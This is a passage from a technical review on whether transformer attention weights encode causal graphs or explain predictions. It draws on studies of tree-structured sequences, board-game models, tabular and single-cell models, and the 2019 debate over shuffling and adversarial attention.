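| Rain and boots, given mud (r = 0) | Not needed | z = 0, independent |
| Conclusion about mud | Not a cause of rain or boots | On a chain between them, or their common cause |

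The attention matrix is the same in both cases, and mud stays linked to rain and to boots. With N = 200, the algorithm finds the right class of graphs. With N = 64, rain and boots appear independent from the start, although both are correlated with mud. The usual explanation for this pattern is that mud is an effect of both, so the algorithm draws arrowheads into mud from both and rules out the true arrow from mud to boots.

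If N isn't a count of independent observations, a significance level of 1% also doesn't guarantee that only 1% of truly independent pairs will look dependent. In CLEANN the level is a setting to adjust, since Rohekar and colleagues advise raising it when the search finds no explanation.

### What the authors claim and how others have responded

Nisimov and colleagues used AAᵀ as a covariance matrix in 2022, a year before the derivation from path sums. They justified this by assuming instead that the attention matrix represents functions in the feature space of a kernel. They also made a weaker claim, writing that they "do not claim that attention-based recommenders learn causal graphs" and describing the graph as a projection of the model.

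The 2023 paper goes further, stating that the attention matrix measures total effects, which are results of interventions. This is hard to reconcile with the later paper on masked models, which limits attention to association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder. In the later paper's account, the arrows come from correlations combined with assumptions.

Published criticism of the derivation itself is scarce. Most of the objections come from researchers who explain why they use something other than ordinary attention weights:

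- *Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes* (2024), which models sequences of events, objects that multiplying attention by the values fuses information from earlier events and hides which one affected which. Its own model predicts the rate of events from the attention scores directly.
- *A Fixed-Point Approach for Causal Generative Modeling* (2024) changes the attention formula because standard attention can't represent a variable without causes. On the directed-path reading, such a variable is a token that attends only to itself. Softmax can come close to this but never reach it, except for the first token in a masked model.
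- Wang and colleagues recover causal graphs from transformers trained on time series, but they do so from gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to each input. They reject raw attention weights because deep layers mix the tokens.

Math cites the proposal's line of work but uses a model's predicted probabilities to test conditional independence, checking whether an event changes the probability of a later one, given the history before it. On simulated sequences with 1,000 types of events, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found, was about 91%. Attention weights from BERT scored about 50%. That baseline used raw weights, so the result is evidence against reading a heatmap as a causal graph but doesn't test ABCD.

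A transformer can also represent a causal model outside its attention weights. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a GPT-style network on text about linear causal models of the same kind as X = GX + U. The network learned to answer counterfactual questions about models for which it had seen only the results of interventions. They decoded the causal model from the residual stream, and altering it there changed the network's answers in predictable ways. Their evidence includes interventions both in the training data and inside the network, whereas ABCD uses neither kind.

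## Attention compared with known causes in the data

To check whether attention tracks causes in the data, researchers need data whose causes they know. They can simulate the data, use games with fixed rules, or disturb a real system and measure what changes. Attention tracks causes less well as the data become less artificial. In one simulated task, training provably makes tokens attend to their direct causes. In living cells, a few simple properties of single genes predict the effects of suppressing a gene, and adding attention does not improve those predictions.

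### Sequences generated from a hidden tree

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses a task in which the causes are known. In a sequence of symbols, each position has at most one parent, which always comes earlier. For example, position 1 might be the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 the parent of 4, and position 3 the parent of 5. A table of probabilities determines how likely each symbol is at a position, given the symbol at its parent. The parent links are the same in every sequence, but each sequence gets a new random table. The last symbol is random, and the model has to predict the symbol at a child of that position.

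The model never sees the tree or the table. A two-layer transformer can still solve the task:

1. In layer 1, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol.
2. In layer 2, the last position attends to every position whose parent has the same symbol as the last position, and averages the symbols it finds there.

Suppose each position's parent is the position before it, and the sequence is A B A C A B A. The symbols that followed A are B, C and B, so the model predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. This is the same mechanism as the induction head that copies "Sally" after "Aunt", except that the model averages over all earlier matches.

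Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution. In a sequence of length T, the weight that each position gives to its parent falls short of 1 by at most a constant divided by T. The proof covers a simplified model in which only two blocks of weights can change, and layer 1 trains before layer 2. They also trained all the weights of two-layer attention-only models in experiments and found the same pattern for a variety of trees.

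The proof works by following the gradient. All scores in layer 1 start at zero, so each position attends equally to everything it can see. How fast the score of position i on position j then grows depends on

gᵢⱼ = Σ P(a at j, b at i) × π(b | a)/μ(b) − 1

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols a and b. Here π(b | a) is the probability of b when the parent is a, and μ(b) is the overall probability of b. The result is averaged over the random tables. The ratio π(b | a)/μ(b) is above 1 if a tends to produce b, so gᵢⱼ is large if the symbols at j and i look like parent and child.

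For the true parent, gᵢⱼ equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two positions:

I = Σ P(a)P(b) × (P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)) − 1)²

This is zero if the two symbols are independent. For any other position j, gᵢⱼ is at most the average of two such quantities: the information between i and its parent and the information between i and j.

The last step uses the data processing inequality, which states that if X affects Z only through Y, then X cannot carry more information about Z than Y does. In a tree, everything the other earlier positions reveal about position i comes through its parent. The parent therefore carries the most information about position i and has the largest gᵢⱼ.

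Suppose there are two symbols. In half of the sequences, a child has the same symbol as its parent with probability 0.9, and in the other half it has the opposite symbol with probability 0.9. In each half, the mutual information between parent and child is 0.64. A grandchild matches its grandparent with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in each half, so their mutual information is 0.41. Therefore gᵢⱼ is 0.64 for the parent and at most (0.64 + 0.41)/2 ≈ 0.52 for the grandparent. The parent's score grows faster, so softmax eventually gives the parent a weight close to 1.

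### Why correlation is enough in the tree

This argument involves no intervention. Mutual information is symmetric, so a child is as informative about its parent as the parent is about the child. If positions could attend to later ones, parent and child would tie at 0.64 in the example. The direction comes from the causal mask and the rule that parents come before their children.

The sequence also contains every common cause. Positions 2 and 3 are correlated because they share a parent, position 1, and their mutual information is 0.41. But position 3 can also attend to position 1, which is more informative. Nichani and colleagues note that training mimics the Chow–Liu algorithm, a classic method that builds a tree by linking the variables that share the most information. If position 1 were missing from the sequences, that method would link position 3 to position 2, although neither affects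 the other.

Even in this ideal case, the causal graph appears in only some of the weights. A position without a parent spreads its attention evenly, so if position 4 has no parent, it gives a weight of 1/4 to itself and to each of the three positions before it. In layer 2, the last position attends to positions that have no causal relation to it, since its symbol is random. The causal graph is in the first layer of this model, whereas Rohekar and colleagues look for it in the last layer.

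The weights also reflect direct causes rather than total effects. A grandparent affects its grandchild through the parent, but its attention weight goes to zero. If the weights reflected influence along any directed path, the grandparent would have kept some weight.

The tree also differs from language because it links positions, whatever symbols they hold. The attention weights in layer 1 are therefore the same for every sequence. In ordinary text, the causal relation between rain and mud doesn't depend on where the two words appear.

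### Several parents and changing graphs

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. For positions with two or three parents, Nichani and colleagues trained models with as many heads as parents, and each head learned to attend to a different parent. They had no proof that this would happen.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, study a different training objective. If every head attends to the position with the most mutual information, all heads attend to the same parent, which they call head collapse. To prevent this, they give each head its own measure, based on how a child typically depends on one particular parent. They prove that with one version of this measure, each head converges on the correct parent.

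However, the researchers first calculate or estimate the measure for each pair of positions, then train the model to move attention towards the largest values instead of training it to predict symbols. This shows that attention can store a graph with several parents per position, but not that ordinary training would make it do so.

In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) let the causal structure vary between sequences, which is closer to language. They construct a three-layer transformer that uses the context to select the right structure, and prove that its mechanism approaches the maximum likelihood solution.

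Attention can also be trained to represent a causal graph. In *Learning Causal Graphs at Scale*, Yin, Gao and Yu (2025) use an attention block to output the direct effects in a linear causal model. They penalise graphs with cycles and assume that all their datasets share the same causal order. The causal meaning comes from these requirements, so the result is little evidence that attention is causal in a model trained only to predict.

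### Othello and chess

Board games have exact rules, and a model can learn them from lists of moves, much as a language model learns from text. Rohekar and colleagues examined an Othello model trained on about 132,000 real games and a chess model trained on about 2.9 million. Both learned to predict the next move without any information about the board or the rules. The test sequences were random legal moves, unlike the moves of players trying to win. On these sequences, the Othello model's next move was legal 95% of the time on average, but 88% after 15 moves.

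For each sequence, they ran a version of ABCD, with its tests of independence, on the heads in the last layer. They also defined a confidence score for the resulting graph:

R = (entropy of the p-values of 0.01 or more) − (entropy of the p-values below 0.01)

Entropy is higher when values are more spread out. The test's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if two moves are independent, and is close to 0 if they are clearly dependent. A head with a clear causal structure should therefore have spread-out p-values above the threshold and clustered ones below it, which gives a high R.

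In both games, the model was more likely to choose a legal move when R was higher. For Othello, they also checked which tests were responsible. They used sequences of 15, 17, 20, 22, 25 and 30 moves and compared the average R before legal and illegal moves:

| Tests included in R | Lengths with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Correlations alone ("raw attention") | 20 |
| Tests that hold one other move constant | 17 |
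| Both of these | 17 and 20 |
| All tests needed to learn the graph | 15, 17, 20 and 22 |

One significant result across six lengths is weak evidence at a 5% threshold, because six independent comparisons would produce at least one by chance about 26% of the time. The correlations alone therefore don't reliably separate legal from illegal moves. Four significant results out of six are much harder to attribute to chance, although the results aren't independent, because the sequences are the same 1,000 games cut to different lengths.

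If attention does contain information about the structure of the game, most of it seems to lie in the relationships among many weights, not in single cells of the heatmap. Another possible explanation is that the conditional tests simply make R less noisy by adding many more p-values, since a sequence of 15 moves has only 105 pairs.

Rohekar and colleagues also removed heads from the Othello model's last layer. Eight heads and 1,000 sequences gave them 8,000 values of R, and they removed either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring share, from 10% to 90%. The model made more legal moves when they removed low-scoring heads than high-scoring ones, so heads with a high R have a greater causal effect on whether the model makes legal moves. However, they didn't compare either order with removing heads at random or by how much each head adds to the output.

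### What legal moves can and cannot show

This is indirect evidence that the graphs are correct, because the experiments test whether moves are legal, not whether the arrows in the graph match the game. An unfamiliar board position might both blur the attention patterns and lead to illegal moves. R would then predict legality even if the graphs had no causal meaning. R also doesn't depend on the true graph, so a clear but wrong structure could score highly. Finally, R is calculated from p-values, so it is also affected by the lack of an obvious sample size for ABCD's tests.

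The rules of Othello determine which earlier moves made a given move possible, so a more direct test would be to list the true arrows and count how many ABCD finds. Rohekar and colleagues do this only for illustrative openings. In their Othello example, White's second move flips a disc that Black's first move had turned black, and it is possible only because of the disc White placed in its first move. The learned graph has arrows to White's second move from both first moves.

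Their chess example shows a difficulty with this approach. One arrow runs from White's first move to a later White move that it makes possible, which follows from the rules. Another runs from White's first move to Black's reply, based on the claim that the first move influenced Black's choice. A model trained on real games would need both kinds of dependence to predict moves well, but checking whether moves are legal can confirm only the first kind.

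### Attention in a model for tables

In simulated tables, attention can be compared directly with the true causal graph. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering*, studied TabPFN v2, which predicts one column of a table from the others. They generated 300 linear and 300 nonlinear causal models, each with 5 to 12 variables. The direct effects ranged in size from 0.5 to 2, with random signs. TabPFN v2 was given 150 complete rows and then made predictions for 50 more.

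They measured how well the target's attention separates its direct causes from the other variables, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen direct cause receives more attention than a randomly chosen other variable, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the six heads, the results for the linear models were:

| Layer | Target is a number | Target is a category |
|---|---|---|
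| 0 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The best single head reached 0.989, but in layer 1 a numerical target attended less to its direct causes than to other variables. Anyone who read that layer's heatmap as a causal graph would get the causal relationships nearly backwards. The nonlinear models showed a similar pattern.

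By layer 11, direct causes again received the most attention, with an average weight of 0.276, compared with 0.076 for indirect causes and for variables that don't affect the target. The correlation between attention and the total effect was negative at every layer, because variables with large total effects tended to be distant causes, which received little attention. Under the directed-path reading of these weights, the correlation should be positive.

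Attention carries some information about the size of a direct effect but almost none about its sign. In layer 11, causes that raise the target received a weight of 0.282, and causes that lower it received 0.272. The correlation between attention and the direct effect in that layer was 0.23, which presumably refers to the effect's absolute size. Li and colleagues describe it as a correlation with the signed effect, but they also report that attention rises with the size of the effect in both directions, which would put a signed correlation near zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so a single weight couldn't represent a negative effect. The sign has to be represented elsewhere, for example in the value vectors.

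### Direct causes or good predictors

Li and colleagues always chose the last variable in the causal order as the target, so no other variable in the table was an effect of the target. This makes it impossible to tell whether attention finds causes or just the best predictors.

Consider again the chain from rain to mud to dirty boots, with direct effects of 0.5 and independent outside inputs of variance 1. If boots are the target, mud is the best predictor, and rain adds nothing once mud is known. Here the best predictor is also the direct cause. If mud is the target, the best linear prediction is

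0.4 × rain + 0.4 × boots

The cause and the effect get exactly the same weight. A model would need to use both to predict well, and its predictions would not show which is the cause.

In general, the variables worth using to predict a target are those in its Markov blanket, the smallest set that makes all other variables useless for predicting it. The blanket contains the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, to infer from wet grass whether it rained, it helps to know whether the sprinkler was on, although sprinklers don't affect rain. If the target has no effects in the table, only its direct causes remain in the blanket. An AUROC of 0.98 is therefore to be expected from a model that has learned to attend to good predictors.

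The weights between the other columns are a harder test, because those columns can have effects as well as causes in the table. Single heads did little better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.512 and 0.520 for the two types of target. A classifier that combined all six heads reached 0.60 to 0.68, but it had learned how to combine them from the true graphs.

*LimiX-2* (2026), which introduces another model for tables, takes each variable in turn as the target, so some of the candidates are effects of the target. It reports that attention encodes which variables have a direct causal link to the target. But it scores only whether a link exists, not its direction, so attention to an effect counts as a success. Recovery of these links was markedly worse in four models, including TabPFN-3, that compute attention between groups of columns, so the result for TabPFN v2 may not carry over to its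 successors.

An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates that a variable's best predictors can differ from its causes. They raised the target's attention scores on selected variables and tested the model on simulated data whose distribution had changed. This improved the AUROC of its predictions by 0.011, while using a random graph brought no gain. Boosting the target's direct and indirect causes worked better when the change altered how the target depends on its causes, but boosting the whole Markov blanket worked better when only the distribution of the other variables changed.

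### Single-cell models and gene knock-down

Biologists want to know which genes regulate others, and some researchers have used attention in single-cell models to try to infer these causal graphs. The models are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, with genes as tokens. If gene A attends to gene B, this is taken as a sign that one may regulate the other.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares attention with the results of real interventions. The main data come from experiments that used CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene at a time in the human cell line K562. For each of 280 such genes, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 others by how strongly attention linked them to it in Geneformer, a model trained on 30 million cells. The AUROC measures how often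 a gene whose activity changed ranks above one whose activity didn't.

Attention scored 0.704 and plain correlation between the two genes' activity levels scored 0.703, a difference well within what chance could produce. The attention came from layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen beforehand using separate data from brain tissue. Choosing the best of the 18 layers by cross-validation raised attention's score to 0.743, a small advantage over correlation. But in experiments that increased a gene's activity, attention scored lower than correlation, 0.55 to 0.65.

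A much simpler measure, ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells, beat both with a score of 0.881. This ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenters suppress, so it can't contain information about which gene regulates which. It probably works because genes with variable activity respond to many kinds of disturbance. The usual comparison with chance, 0.5, is therefore misleading, since a score of 0.7 may reflect properties of single genes.

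To find out whether attention adds anything, Kendiukhov combined three properties of each gene in a statistical model: its average activity, its variance and how often it went undetected. The table gives the results for K562 and for RPE1, a line of retinal cells:

| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
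| Three gene properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention, among genes with similar properties | 0.609 | 0.568 |

In RPE1 cells, attention scored 0.09 higher than correlation across 1,251 suppressed genes, but this advantage nearly disappeared among genes with similar properties, where attention fell to 0.568 and correlation to 0.561, both close to chance. Adding attention to the three gene properties improved the prediction by only 0.0001. The number of genes analysed did not explain the original advantage. The RPE1 analysis had included more genes than the K562 analysis, but restricting it to 2,000 genes increased the advantage.

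Kendiukhov concludes that attention in RPE1 is a better proxy for the properties of single genes but not a better guide to regulation. This fits how attention works, because an attention score can contain a term that depends only on the attended token, as in GPT-2. Such a term would favour the same genes whichever gene is attending.

Attention in Geneformer reflects some biology. In early layers it partly matches known interactions between proteins, and in layer 15 it matches a database of known gene regulation with an AUROC of 0.75. It is unclear how much of the database match remains after controlling for gene activity, because one analysis in the paper finds that about 76% of the signal disappears and another finds that 97% remains. Neither kind of information improved predictions of what happens when a gene is suppressed.

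### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they match the database of known regulation, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads did not significantly change the AUROC, which stayed between 0.701 and 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov infers that the supposedly regulatory heads are causally less important than random ones.

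The inference is doubtful because the outcome in this experiment appears to be the AUROC of the attention links, not the quality of the model's predictions. The starting value, 0.704, is the layer 13 figure. The score stayed at exactly 0.704 after removing all the heads in layer 14, and also after switching off the feed-forward part of layer 15. Neither change could affect the score if the links come from layer 13, since later layers can't affect earlier ones. The heads that best match known regulation tend to be in late layers, so removing them may have little effect on layer 13, while 20 random heads would usually include several from earlier layers.

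Another check in the same paper supports this explanation. The top-ranked heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as the same number of random heads did, so they evidently matter for something. The comparison with single-gene properties doesn't depend on the removal experiments, so the main negative result still stands.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that this result lacks a positive control, a case in which the method recovers a known regulatory network. Another limit is that suppressing a gene shows its total effect, including effects through other genes. If attention tracks direct causes, as in the tree and the simulated tables, it could miss many of the genes that respond.

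### When association lines up with causation

In all of these models, training rewards attention for helping with prediction. Attention can then pick out causes when the best available predictors happen to be the direct causes. How far the data meet that condition differs between the tests:

| Data | Can a token attend to its effects? | Are there hidden common causes? | What the test compares attention with |
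|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tree | No, because of the mask | No | Direct causes |
| Othello and chess | No, because of the mask | Players' plans, in the training games | Whether the next move is legal |
| Simulated tables | No for the target, yes for other columns | No | Direct causes |
| Gene activity | Yes | Very likely, such as the state of the cell | Total effects of suppressing a gene |

A cell's state can make the activity of genes correlate even when the genes don't affect each other. For example, a cell preparing to divide activates many genes at once, so their activity levels are correlated. A model that has to predict one gene's activity from the others' should use this correlation, even if suppressing one of the genes would do nothing to the rest. More training data of the same kind would only make the model's estimate of the correlation more precise.

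Knowing the order of events in time rules out reverse causation but not a common cause. A barometer falls before a storm and helps to forecast it, but holding the needle in place wouldn't stop the storm, because both depend on air pressure. Wang and colleagues describe Granger causality, a standard test of whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another, as a measure of predictive, not structural, causation. They stress that recovering true causes from time series requires assumptions about structure.

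Ordinary text is further from the ideal than any of the simulated data. Writers often mention effects before causes, so the mask can hide the cause instead of the effect. They also leave out most of what they know, and those unstated facts act as hidden common causes of the words. A language model's attention heads must also handle grammar, repetition and style, for which the most useful earlier token is often not a cause of anything.

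## Experiments that reassign attention weights

A researcher can leave a text unchanged, alter how a model distributes its attention over the words, and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the attention weights influenced the prediction. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, and in several papers published in 2019, researchers disagreed about what it means.

The dispute was about whether attention explains a model's predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the main papers used a narrow definition of explanation, which requires the weights to reflect how responsible each input token is for the prediction. This definition concerns influence inside the model, not causes in the data.

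Most of the classifiers in those papers were recurrent networks, and none was a transformer. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates an internal state as it goes. If it reads from both ends, the resulting vector for each word, its hidden state, can contain information about every other word. An attention layer then gives each hidden state hⱼ a weight aⱼ and adds them up:

o = Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ

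A final layer turns o into the prediction. The hidden states serve as value vectors, but there is only one head, in one layer, with one row of weights for the whole text. The weights can therefore affect the prediction only through the sum o.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, to judge film reviews, recognise diabetes in hospital records, answer questions about news articles and do several similar tasks. They then changed the attention weights in two ways, without changing the hidden states:

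- Shuffling: they reassigned the weights to the words at random, 100 times per text, and took the median change in the prediction.
- Adversarial search: they looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

They measured the difference between two sets of weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the sets are identical and about 0.69 if no word has a nonzero weight in both. For example, swapping the first two weights in (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives a divergence of 0.31.

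One reviewer in Jain and Wallace's data calls a film a waste of time. The network gave this review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention heatmap highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by 0.006.

Jain and Wallace found many similar cases in all their datasets, often with a divergence close to the maximum. The main exception was the hospital records of patients whom the network classified as diabetic. Changing the weights for these records did change the prediction, probably because a few telltale words indicate the disease. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

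### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter, regardless of which words those states came from. They set some of the weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that the weights still summed to 1, and checked whether the classifier chose a different category. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, choosing from five or ten categories.

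Serrano and Smith's main models attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. In 84 to 90% of texts, neither removing the most attended sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision. When only one of the two removals changed it, it was usually the removal of the most attended sentence. The weights therefore carried some information about importance, but a single sentence rarely decided the outcome. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because the evidence is spread across sentences. In a question about sport, for example, several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

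They also removed items one after another, starting with the largest attention weight, until the decision flipped. For comparison, they repeated the removals in order of gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the decision. In every model with an encoder (a component that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient order flipped the decision with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

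Unlike the attention ranking, the gradient ranking reflects the hidden state that each weight multiplies, but it does not reflect the size of the weight.

### Why the prediction can stay the same

A recurrent encoder can make the attention weights matter less by spreading information across the hidden states. Suppose the three words of a short review have sentiment values of 6, 0 and 0, and the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the network attends to these values directly, the output is 4.8, and swapping the first two weights lowers it to 0.6. Now suppose an encoder has mixed the words, so that the values are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. With the same weights, the output is 2.07, and the swap lowers it only to 2.00.

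In general, the change in the output is Σⱼ Δaⱼhⱼ. The changes in the weights add up to zero, so anything that all the hidden states share cancels out. The first word in the example still makes the review positive, and without it all three mixed values would be close to zero. But the network can get this information from any of the three positions.

Experiments with other encoders support this explanation. When the model had no encoder, Serrano and Smith had to remove a far smaller share of the weights to flip a decision, and ranking the weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. An encoder that combines information only from neighbouring words gave results in between. Jain and Wallace found that the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was 0.37 for film reviews with an LSTM, but about 0.65 with an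 encoder that processes each word separately.

Measuring predictions as probabilities can also hide an effect. The final layer of a two-way classifier computes a score and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of −4.6 gives a probability of 0.01, and any score below about −3.9 gives a probability within 0.01 of that. For a confident prediction, the adversarial search therefore treats many different scores as the same.

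If reassigning the attention weights leaves a prediction unchanged, more than one set of weights can produce that prediction. This doesn't show that the original weights had no effect, since each weight still determines how strongly the output responds to a change in the vector it multiplies, as in a transformer's head.

The adversarial search is especially weak evidence that attention has no effect, because it looks for weights that leave the prediction unchanged. In the review without an encoder, the weights 0.8, 0.2 and 0 also give an output of 4.8, even though the swap lowers it to 0.6. Shuffling is a better test because it doesn't choose the new weights by their result. If most shuffles change the prediction little, the prediction is insensitive to how attention is distributed over that text, at least while the hidden states stay fixed.

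### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected first that attention may provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. Film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result. They also objected that the trained network computes its weights from the hidden states and might never produce the ones that Jain and Wallace substituted. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) also raised this second objection, and manipulated attention through training instead.

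Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran four experiments with LSTMs on two-way classification. In the simplest one, they trained networks that had to attend equally to every word. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news texts and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. They concluded that these datasets were unsuitable for the debate, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". F1 fell more on the diabetes dataset, from 0.775 to 0.706.

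They then trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without any manipulation. The weights were surprisingly stable for short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but for patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the large differences Jain and Wallace had found were less remarkable.

Next, they trained an adversary, a complete network that had to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. It used one set of parameters for all texts rather than a separate search for each. This was harder but often possible. On longer film reviews from IMDb, one adversary's attention diverged from the original's by 0.615, and its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original.

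Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation and had to use a given set of weights to combine them. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
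| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better in the simple network than the weights that network learned itself, so they evidently pick out words that are informative on their own. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The anemia dataset is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to its skew and to a few highly predictive words that the adversary couldn't avoid giving weight to.

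This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary attention weights. It is weaker evidence about what influenced the LSTM, because a word can be informative about a review even if the LSTM didn't rely on it. The adversaries show that two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. But training an adversary changes the hidden states as well as the attention weights, so it doesn't measure the effect of attention in the original network.

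In a later joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), one author from each paper agreed that both searches had found adversarial weights, and that the answer to the title's question depends on the dataset and the model. They concluded that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but they were less hopeful about using attention in transformers to explain single predictions. A LLaMA model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 rows of weights for a text of 100 tokens, whereas the LSTM classifiers produced one row.

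### Tasks in which changed attention matters

The results of 2019 came mainly from classifying single texts. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, repeated the experiments on tasks that involve two texts. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they trained recurrent networks with equal weights, but they also imposed equal or shuffled weights on networks that had already learned to use attention. The table gives the change in accuracy, or in BLEU for translation:

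| Task | Original score | Equal weights, retrained | Equal weights, not retrained | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

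The two rows for reviews show that a trained network can depend on attention even when the task doesn't require it. A network trained with equal weights from the start does almost as well as one with learned attention, but removing attention from a network that has learned to use it lowers its score by about six points. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights measures only whether the task requires attention.

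Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between tasks by noting that attention over a single text acts like a gate, scaling each hidden state by an amount that depends mainly on the state itself. They infer that such weights don't reflect the reasons for a prediction. That doesn't follow, because a gate can still affect what passes through it, as the losses on Yelp suggest.

The large losses on SNLI result from the network's design. The classifier receives only a weighted sum of the words in one sentence, and the other sentence can affect the result only by changing the weights. With equal weights, the network can't use the other sentence at all, and its accuracy falls to 34%, about what guessing among three answers would give. This design guarantees that the weights influence the prediction.

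Vashishth and colleagues also tested transformers by shuffling the weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a translation model. This substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task, including the classification of single texts. The translation model's performance fell most when they shuffled the attention that carries information from the source sentence to the translation. In a transformer, shuffling the weights in one layer also changes the vectors that later layers use. The experiment therefore shows that the attention pattern as a whole has a large effect, but not that the tokens with the largest weights are responsible for it.

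A milder change did much less harm. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's attention matrix in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with its average over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the input. They then trained a small classifier on the altered model's outputs. Performance on six tasks fell by only 8% on average, and replacing half of the matrices usually made little difference. Models that performed better before the change lost more performance.

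It would be a mistake to conclude that attention has little influence in these models. Here are some of the results for RoBERTa-base, where higher is better:

| Attention matrices | Judging grammaticality | Finding names | Labelling parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average over many texts | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
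| All weights set to zero | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The model finds names nearly as well with the average weights as with the original ones, but it does very badly when information can't flow between tokens. Most of the average matrices direct attention to the token itself or its neighbours, so the model appears to rely on a fixed pattern like this. A weight can influence every prediction even if it is nearly the same for every text.

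In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent of the equal-weights test on transformers by training some with fixed, random attention patterns. These models classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for a standard transformer. But when the task was to find the value paired with a given key earlier in the sequence, their accuracy was 11%, compared with 100% for the standard transformer. They were also clearly worse at predicting text.

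In another variant, Dong and colleagues fixed the query and key matrices at their random starting values but trained everything else. The attention weights could still depend on the text, because the rest of the model determines the vectors that those matrices multiply. This variant reached 97% on the retrieval task and developed induction heads. Thus transformers, like recurrent networks, can classify reviews without attention weights that adapt to the text, but they need such weights for retrieval.

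### Can anyone alter attention surgically?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that no experiment of this kind can provide a causal explanation. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation states how the outcome would have differed if its cause had been different. Showing this requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while holding other relevant causes fixed.

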